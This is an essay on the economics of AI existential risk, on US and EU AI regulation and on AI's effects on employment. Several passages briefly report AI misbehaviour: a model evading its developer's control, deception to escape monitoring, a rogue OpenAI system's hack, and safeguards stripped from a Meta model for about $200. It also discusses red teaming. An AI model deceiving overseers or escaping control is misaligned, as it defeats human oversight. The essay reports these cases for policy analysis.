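Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, began with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's economic output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of those at risk, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much a purely selfish person would spend to reduce a one-time risk of extinction. In his model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

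s / (1 − s) = η · δ · V

where δ is the risk, V is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With η at 0.01, δ at 1 per cent and V at 180, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent, so the person would spend a little under 2 per cent of income.

Jones's full model gives much larger numbers. In the baseline case, AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In a third of the runs,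 the best amount was zero because the risk was low or the spending achieved too little.

These percentages look too high. Eliminating the half of the baseline risk that can be removed is worth $50,000 to each person, but spending 15.8 per cent of $85,000 every year for ten years costs $134,000. The equations appear to compare the benefits of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. When benefits and costs cover the same period, even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so a selfish person would spend nothing.

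The $100,000 estimate doesn't depend on the model, so it still stands, but how much safety a dollar can buy now matters more. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, although their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war. On Jones's baseline assumptions, the same money would lower the risk from AI by about 0.005 percentage points. Two people who care equally about the unborn could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether safety research works.

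Concern for future people can still decide a close case. Jones considers a modest version that counts only as many future people as are alive today. This triples the value of survival and raises his baseline answer from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. With the costs counted in full, the same tripling would raise the return on the first dollar from about 40 cents to $1.20, making the investment worthwhile.

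The value of avoiding extinction also depends on how good people expect the future to be. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found that a benevolent planner would give up at least 70 per cent of consumption each year to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. They assume that AI will bring indefinite prosperity if humanity survives.

### How unlikely a disaster must be before people can ignore it

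Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, defends a rule of risk management that doesn't mention future generations: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher, was answering a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI. He compares his rule to where the burden of proof falls in medicine and law. Emergency departments accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

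Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100. AI could kill eight billion people, so Price proposes a much stricter standard. He regards commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI.

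His rule is more useful for identifying risks that deserve attention than for setting budgets. Removing a 1-in-10-million chance that everybody dies would save 34 expected American lives, worth $340 million. That would justify funding a research programme but not halting an industry. The comparison with emergency medicine also fits less well when the precaution has serious downsides. A false alarm about a heart attack leads to some tests and a night in hospital, whereas a long and unnecessary halt to AI development could lead to deaths if it delayed new medicines.

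### Doubts about the numbers

No global catastrophe of this size has happened, so nobody can calculate its probability from past frequencies. Shulman and Thornley call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and note that machine learning researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the wording changed slightly. Price replies that rough and disputed estimates are normal in risk management. Price argues that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials either, and that doing nothing is also a decision that needs a justification. Shulman and Thornley add that the risk often only has to be above some low threshold. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent rather than 10, but not to someone who thinks it is one in a million, because a policy could then reduce the risk by at most one in a million.

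A policy may also fail to lower the risk at all. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids. It could save humanity from a large impact, but miners and armed forces would probably use it too, and they might be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it. Something similar may apply to AI. A commenter on Mathers's forum post *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (2025) pointed out that longtermists disagree widely about whether speeding up "safe" AI research makes catastrophe more or less likely.

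This doubt can change the result even when a policy will probably help. Suppose Shulman and Thornley's package had a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction would be 0.02 points, worth about $129 billion, which is less than the package's $400 billion cost. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of their nuclear proposals, and say the subject needs more investigation as well as more funding. The same reasoning supports researching whether a safety measure works before a government spends heavily on it.

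Critics also worry that a government that multiplies the probability of a harm by its size could justify banning almost anything. This problem is called Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an unimaginably large reward, or threatens an unimaginably large harm. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if you multiply probability by size, he can always name a number large enough to make you hand over the wallet.

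Counting future generations can make tiny reductions in existential risk seem extremely valuable. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, discusses an example from Nick Bostrom, who supposed that the future could contain 10¹⁶ human lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the same reduction is worth 80 lives. Counting only living people therefore limits the value of reducing the risk. If each American life is valued at $10 million, all American lives together are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so removing a one-in-a-trillion chance that all Americans die is worth only $3,400.

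Price instead replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. Price is right about that, but the chance that one particular law or grant will prevent the disaster may still be tiny, and anyone deciding whether to spend the money needs to know that chance.

### Thorstad's case against astronomical value

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people matter as much as present ones. He argues that reducing existential risk may still be worth much less than longtermists believe, especially if they are right that the danger is high. Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the chance of extinction in each century. If r never changes, the expected value of humanity's future is

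v · (1 − r) / r

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk per century, r, is 20 per cent, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f · v, where v is the value of one century of human life, whatever the value of r. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth just one century of human life, because people who survive this century face the same danger in the next.

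Longtermists can avoid this conclusion if the danger is temporary. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, if the risk later falls to a permanently lower level.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
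| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. The first is in danger only for a weekend and can expect a long life if he survives, so safety is worth a great deal to him. The second is in danger for a year and will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he might as well enjoy the time he has. Thorstad doubts that the danger to humanity will be brief, because the technologies that create it will keep improving.

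Preventing one danger is also worth less when others remain. In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad reworks a published estimate that a $250 billion biosecurity programme would save a year of life for between $18 and $50. Once he includes a 20 per cent total risk of extinction per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

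*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, disputes the assumption that the risk is constant. Nuclear war can happen in any century, but humanity may have to survive the arrival of superintelligence only once. Uncertainty about the rate also raises the estimated chance of long-term survival. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has less than a 1-in-22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. If the true rate is equally likely to be a tenth of that, the overall chance is about 18 per cent. The reply also suggests, as an admittedly subjective judgement, a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. In the discussion that Mathers started, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt adds that the future population could be vast, since some people hope to create great numbers of digital minds.

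These replies make a constant 20 per cent risk hard to defend, but they don't show that the danger will be short. Thorstad also sets aside the most important possibility here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period by helping a single authority control the other risks. He accepts that some measures may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to living people alone, and that his models give little reason to reject them, so someone could agree with him entirely and still support spending $10 billion on AI safety.

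### How much the living should give up

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments only for policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations would go much further, and might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or cut pensions and medical care to fund self-sufficient underground colonies. Voters would reject such policies, and Shulman and Thornley believe they would add little safety, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and each measure makes the next less useful. If two measures would each halve a 1 per cent risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter of a point.

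People who care only about the living may have reason to oppose proposals that would slow AI down, even if they support spending to reduce its risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without some great medical advance. He concludes that, if only existing people count, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Jones had earlier found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers mortality.

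Suppose that superintelligence would give people another 400 years of life, but that launching it now has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Waiting five years would halve that chance. A 40-year-old with a 1 per cent chance of dying during the wait can expect 360 more years from launching now and about 376 from waiting. For an 80-year-old with a 30 per cent chance of dying during the wait, launching now still gives 360 expected years, but waiting gives 266. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would wait in either case, and would keep waiting for much smaller improvements in safety. Bostrom says in a forum introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out the perspective of minimising existential risk, and that other factors would matter to an overall judgement.

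### Whether a few survivors are enough

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. The first war would do most of the harm that the second would do to people alive today. But Parfit thought killing the last 1 per cent made the far greater difference, because the survivors could otherwise rebuild and their descendants could live for a very long time. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, only 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when people were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

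How much weight people give future generations affects which policies they want. A refuge for a few thousand people would save almost nobody alive today, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but it could preserve humanity's whole future. Shulman and Thornley would base the decision on how much citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. If each American paid $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion annually, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges. Concern for future generations could also change which risks take priority. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the chance that nuclear war permanently ruins humanity's prospects at only 0.1 per cent. A strict longtermist might therefore move money from nuclear arms control to AI.

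Parfit's comparison assumes that the population would recover. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, dispute this using standard economic models of fertility. If a war kills half the population and destroys half the factories, houses and machines, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages stay the same, people have as many children as they would have had anyway, and every later generation is half the size it would otherwise have been. Preventing such a war could then be as valuable for the long term, in proportion to the lives at stake, as preventing extinction. The population does recover in a model where scarce natural resources limit its size, but in that model permanently expanding those resources can do as much for the long term as saving lives.

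Refuges are also less useful against AI than against a nuclear winter. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent machine in control of the Earth could probably deal with a few colonists on Mars, and people in a bunker would be easier to reach.

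## Policies that serve both kinds of concern

*Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024), by three American law professors, makes a thorough case for laws that address both long-term and near-term risks. It argues that governments should regulate AI as a technology, and not only in particular uses such as hiring and lending. Under this proposal, developers would need permission before building a new system or putting one to a new use, and officials would oversee its design, training, testing and release.

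An accident at OpenAI illustrates why Arbel and colleagues want oversight to start early. Programmers training a language model on people's ratings accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce whatever people rated worst. OpenAI had told its raters to give sexually explicit text very low marks, and by the end the model wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Arbel and colleagues would treat this as a major accident. People worried about offensive chatbots and people worried about machines with the wrong goals both have reason to want checks on training runs.

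Arbel and colleagues also argue that writing a separate law for each risk would be slow and leave gaps. People can alter a model after its developer releases it, and officials can't police every later use. In one experiment, researchers spent about $200 removing the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The altered model answered a request for help obtaining the 1918 influenza virus.

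Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that early rules make later ones easier to adopt, because a legislature that already has an AI law can amend it when a new danger appears. Officials who screen models for present harms would also have a better chance of spotting a dangerous one.

They accept that many uses of AI need their own rules, so they claim only that the two concerns share a large core of policy. Under the licensing system that Arbel and colleagues describe, a developer might have to justify a system on grounds such as safety, non-discrimination and accuracy, "depending on the system at issue". That qualification weakens the claim considerably, because two companies could apply to the same office and have to prove quite different things. The maker of a hiring tool might have to show that it is fair, while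 the maker of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) might have to show that it can't help anyone build a weapon.

### How existing laws divide the harms

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses both kinds of concern through separate sets of rules. One set applies to systems used for "high-risk" purposes, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Suppliers of these systems must manage the risks, examine their data for bias and make human oversight possible. The other set depends on how capable a general-purpose model is. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophe and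 includes large-scale damage to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the EU's deadlines for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards first. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original timetable, as the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions notes, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The EU can therefore punish a developer for neglecting systemic risk at least 16 months before the high-risk duties bind a company that sells CV-sorting software.

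Most American states that regulate AI have started with bias, discrimination or decisions about consumers, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. California and New York have passed laws specifically about catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too.

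California and New York define catastrophic risk identically, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

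- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Colorado initially focused on discrimination. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, with annual impact assessments and reports of discrimination to the attorney general, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes. The law never took effect. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) recounts two years of delays, failed amendments and a federal lawsuit, after which the state replaced the law with a narrower one in May 2026.

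The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when an automated tool materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. The company must tell people when it uses such a tool and explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days. It must also let them correct wrong data and offer a human review where that is "commercially reasonable". Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares these rights to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The new law drops the specific duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out, though the state's older discrimination laws still apply. The attorney general published draft rules in August and must adopt final ones before 1 January 2027, according to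 the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

| Rules | Harms covered | What triggers the duties | Who enforces them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Damage to health, safety and fundamental rights, including discrimination | The system's purpose | Mainly national authorities | Duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028 |
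| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Large-scale damage to health, safety, rights or society | The model's capability, presumed above 10²⁵ training calculations | AI Office | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Training above 10²⁶ calculations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Attorney general | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Same as California | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Begins 1 January 2027 |
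| Colorado SB 26-189 | Opaque or mistaken automated decisions about individuals | A tool's material influence on an important decision | Attorney general | Begins 1 January 2027 |

Suppose a CV-sorting tool unfairly rejects 100,000 women. The EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's law are relevant, but California's and New York's laws are not, because losing a job opportunity is neither an injury nor property damage, and 100,000 separate rejections are not a single incident. If a frontier model helps someone make a nerve agent, California's and New York's laws are relevant and the other two are not. Colorado's law doesn't apply, because the model hasn't influenced a decision about anyone's job or loan.

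The American laws also give some evidence about whether early rules help bring about later ones. New York borrowed definitions from California, so one catastrophe law helped produce another. But Colorado's early law on discrimination did not lead to a catastrophe law there, and its legislators later amended the law to remove duties. New York's legislators also weakened their law. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but the final version contains no such ban. A handful of laws passed within two years can't settle the question. Further evidence from the states may also be delayed, because a discussion draft in Congress, described in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), would override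 state laws on model development for three years.

### Testing models

Testers can check a hiring tool for bias by comparing its decisions across groups. If the tool shortlists 30 per cent of male applicants and 18 per cent of female applicants, the women's rate is 60 per cent of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80 per cent is a warning sign. The tester needs many realistic applications and must know each applicant's sex or ethnicity, which creates a privacy problem. The EU's July amendments extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as Orrick notes.

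Specialists in biology or computer security test for dangerous capabilities by trying to get the model to help with an attack, sometimes with its safeguards removed, to find out how much it could help a determined criminal. Unlike a hiring test, this doesn't require any applicants, and one alarming answer may be enough reason for the developer to add safeguards or hold the model back. After a hiring test, the employer can likewise adjust the tool or drop it. A CV sorter that can't write a sentence would easily pass the dangerous-capabilities test but might still fail the hiring test.

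Tokson and colleagues have a better example of a shared test in red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. It can reveal toxic answers, how easily people can manipulate the model, and how much dangerous information the model contains. A trick that gets a chatbot to write racist abuse may also get it to explain how to grow a pathogen, so a developer who blocks the trick may prevent both. People with near-term concerns and people with long-term concerns can want much the same test of a model's defences against misuse, even though they need different tests of what it does in ordinary use.

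### Safety plans and incident reports

New York's law requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, to follow it, and to summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. Developers also choose their own thresholds for when a model is dangerous, so a company with a lax plan could easily comply.

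The plan has to cover cybersecurity and internal management, which may also help prevent ordinary failures. But its risk assessments cover only catastrophic risks. A worker who fears discrimination would want a plan from the employer, who decides how to use the tool. Colorado's 2024 Act would have required companies that use high-risk systems to have a similar risk management programme, but the state removed the requirement in 2026, according to the privacy group EPIC.

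Incident reports could serve both kinds of concern. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to its new office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat, and its reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Brookings. New York's office can pass reports to other agencies, which might be able to stop the harm from spreading.

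The definition of an incident is narrow, however. In New York, losing control of a frontier model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without hurting anyone if the deception shows a greater risk of catastrophe. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that California's law did not cover a hack by a rogue OpenAI system in 2026. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. Including smaller incidents would suit people with either concern, because a break-in harms its victims now and may also be a sign of worse to come.

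Biased decisions are harder to include in a 72-hour reporting rule. Discrimination usually appears as a pattern across many decisions, so a company may not be able to say when the 72 hours began. A government could collect reports of hacking and discrimination through the same website, but it would need separate definitions and probably separate deadlines.

### Whistleblowers, auditors and courts

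A single law could protect whistleblowers who report either kind of harm. An engineer who knows that her employer has hidden bad test results needs protection from dismissal whether the tests concerned racial bias or bioweapons. The law doesn't have to list the harms she might discover. She could take her evidence to a regulator, who could investigate.

SB 53 is much narrower than this. Developers must maintain reporting channels and policies against retaliation, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains, but the law's main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Engineers who work on hiring software, or who build frontier models but have no safety duties, may have to rely on other laws. New York's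 final Act has no whistleblower provision. An earlier version would have barred companies from firing staff who flagged risks, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

That earlier version also required a third party to review the developer's safety plan. The final Act requires developers to explain how they use outside assessors and to publish how much those assessors were involved in examining each new model. A developer could apparently comply by admitting that the assessors did very little. Stronger audit laws could use the same rules on independence, confidentiality and access to records for both kinds of concern. The auditors would need different skills, since auditing a hiring tool requires an understanding of statistics and employment law, while auditing a new model for safety requires judging whether it could help a hacker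 or escape its developer's control. The results of the first audit would go to employers choosing a hiring tool, and the results of the second would go to regulators deciding whether a developer has told the truth about its model.

An injured person can sue before any official has noticed the problem. Arbel and colleagues regard lawsuits as an early warning system, because suing can usually bring a problem to public notice faster than lobbying. A general rule against carelessness can apply to very different injuries, but Shavell's work implies that it deters a firm less when the harm exceeds what the firm could pay. Legislators also have to decide which company pays for the harm.

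In Colorado, the developer and the user of a discriminatory tool share liability according to their fault, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. The developer is liable only if the user used the tool as the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. This is a reasonable rule for hiring software, but a similar rule for frontier models would excuse the developer whenever a terrorist misused one, which is one of the main things people with long-term concerns want the law to prevent. According to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), New York's Act creates no new right to sue, and California's legislators dropped liability provisions from SB 53 before passing it.

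### One regulator or several

Even if the rules have to differ, one institution might be able to enforce them all. It would need many of the same resources for either job, including engineers who understand AI models, legal power to demand documents, and a secure place to keep incident reports. It would also oversee some of the same companies, since a hiring tool may run on a frontier model. If applicants complain about several hiring tools that use the same model, the fault may lie in the model, and the officials who supervise its developer need to know about the complaints.

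Technical staff are scarce. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into good legal requirements. Colorado's budget makes the problem worse. The state gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year to implement its new law, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. That is unlikely to pay for an experienced machine-learning engineer. A larger agency that already employed engineers to examine frontier models could lend one to a discrimination case for a few weeks.

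Combining the jobs would also have drawbacks. Colorado's enforcers are consumer-protection lawyers, while California sends its incident reports to emergency planners, who may know how to respond to an outbreak but have no particular reason to know whether an employer's shortlist was fair. Existing regulators often understand an industry better than a new AI agency would. Colorado relies on this expertise by accepting the notices that lenders already send under federal credit law, if they also contain what the state requires. A single AI regulator would have to learn what the other agencies know or keep asking them.

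Openness is another difficulty for a single office. Colorado's law depends on companies telling people how a tool affected them. New York exempts incident reports and assessments of internal AI use from its public-records law, and lets officials consider trade secrets and national security before passing them on. One office could follow both sets of rules, but it would have to keep much of its frontier work from the staff who deal with the public.

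A combined agency would also have to decide which problem comes first. People file complaints about jobs and loans, but nobody files one about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so routine cases could crowd out work on preventing catastrophes. After a frightening incident, the agency's director might instead move every engineer to frontier models and delay discrimination cases. Legislators who fund two agencies have to choose openly how much each gets, but if they fund one, they leave much of that choice to its director, who may make it without public debate.

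New York has protected its frontier work from some of this competition. Its new office charges large frontier developers for the cost of administering the RAISE Act, so the work doesn't depend entirely on the state's general budget. Because the charge covers only that Act, the office can't simply raise it to pay for investigations of hiring tools.

Arbel and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about a single regulator. They want governments to use a variety of methods so that the failure of one doesn't lead to catastrophe. The same reasoning applies to institutions. If an industry gained too much influence over the only AI regulator, people with near-term concerns and people with long-term concerns would both lose their protection.

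Hadfield and Clark propose that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. Some regulators could check hiring tools and others frontier models, while a single public body supervised them all. The arrangement would work better for hiring, because the public body could compare the results of different private regulators and remove the bad ones. Good and lucky regulators of catastrophic risk would be much harder to tell apart, since both would have a record of no catastrophes. Companies might then choose whichever regulator was cheapest or least demanding.

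The EU has one AI Act but divides its enforcement. The July amendments expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, but national authorities still do much of the work. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the amendments also clarified which authority is responsible for what. Governments could share more resources without merging their regulators. For example, an employment agency and a frontier regulator could keep separate budgets but both rely on a public laboratory to test models and lend them engineers. The employment agency would decide whether a hiring tool was unlawful, and the frontier regulator would decide whether a developer had done enough to make its model safe.

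## What job losses and democratic erosion call for

Software that works exactly as intended can lead to job losses and democratic erosion. An accurate face-recognition system, for example, can help a government track its critics, and better testing would, if anything, make it better at this. Addressing these harms therefore requires policies on incomes, taxes, policing and political power, most of which would leave the model itself unchanged.

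### What the job figures show

In *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the non-profit RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued. They extended the trend from 2005 to 2019, which gave about 33.4 million white-collar jobs by now. The actual number is about 31.9 million, as Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs*. RAISE US is backed by two dozen large companies and philanthropies, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*.

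The gap comes from people employers never hired, and the researchers say only that AI may be a cause. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The estimate also depends heavily on how fast white-collar employment would otherwise have grown. If that growth had been a quarter of a percentage point a year slower after 2019, the gap would be more than a third smaller.

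Payroll records show a clearer pattern among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data from ADP, the largest American provider of payroll software. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for firm-wide changes. Employment among experienced workers held steady.

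The three economists revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026. On a simpler measure, the gap for young workers widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, according to an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu by 冷眸 (2026), *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*. The figure is how far their employment in the exposed occupations has fallen behind their employment in the others, not the share who lost their jobs. The economists don't claim to have proved that AI is responsible. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was widespread, and the gap narrows when they take education into account.

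Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such damage in unemployment. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change this result. The two studies can both be right, because a graduate who fails to find work as a junior analyst and takes a job in a café widens the gap in the payroll data but isn't unemployed.

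Workers' share of income has also fallen to a record low. It was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, down from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). AI can't explain most of that fall. A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that the share has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, so about 7 of the 11 points were lost long before ChatGPT existed. The economist Gregory Daco attributes the recent decline to productivity gains that largely predate the AI boom (interviewed in Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). On a different measure, pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, which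 puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

This evidence is good enough to justify helping young people into a first office job, but it does not show that AI has reduced total employment. First jobs matter partly because people learn in them. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Heck described "Gateway" occupations, such as bookkeeping and customer service, from which workers move up to better-paid jobs. AI can reduce the number of these jobs. It can also take over the simple tasks through which newcomers learned their trade, which harms even those who are hired.

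### Replacing lost income

The usual remedies for unemployment were designed for people who have lost a job. The table shows how much the main proposals would also help other people.

| Response | Someone laid off | Someone never hired | If nearly all paid work disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Part of the old wage, for some months | Usually nothing | Payments run out |
| Wage insurance | Tops up a worse-paid new job | Nothing | Nothing |
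| Retraining | Useful if other occupations are growing | Useful on the same condition | Little use |
| Equal taxes on labour and capital | Makes replacement less attractive | Makes hiring cheaper | Little use |
| Bargaining power | Can win notice, severance pay or limits on AI | Little, and may favour existing staff | Little, because a strike would stop nothing |
| Cash or capital shares for all | An income | An income | An income, if the state can tax or own the AI businesses |

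American unemployment insurance typically replaces about half of a worker's wage, up to a cap, for no more than about six months. It gives people time to look for a suitable job, though longer benefits also tend to lengthen the search. Claimants need a record of recent earnings, so graduates who have never been hired don't qualify. If the Burning Glass Institute is right about the cause of the gap, unemployment insurance, the best-known remedy, doesn't help most of the people affected.

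Wage insurance pays people who accept a lower-paid job. If a bookkeeper who earned $48,000 takes a job at $38,000, a scheme that covers half the loss pays her $5,000 a year, often for two years. The United States ran such a scheme for workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner, and the scheme paid for itself. The result is encouraging for a bookkeeper who can find other work, but it comes from a setting where trade had closed particular factories and other employers were still hiring.

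Retraining has a similar limitation. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to change occupation in the next decade. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 per cent of growing jobs require a credential. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, by Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022), reviews randomised trials of courses that prepare low-wage workers for a particular industry. The best of these raised earnings by well over a tenth. But the courses screened applicants and gave participants a lot of individual support, so a national scheme open to everyone would probably achieve less.

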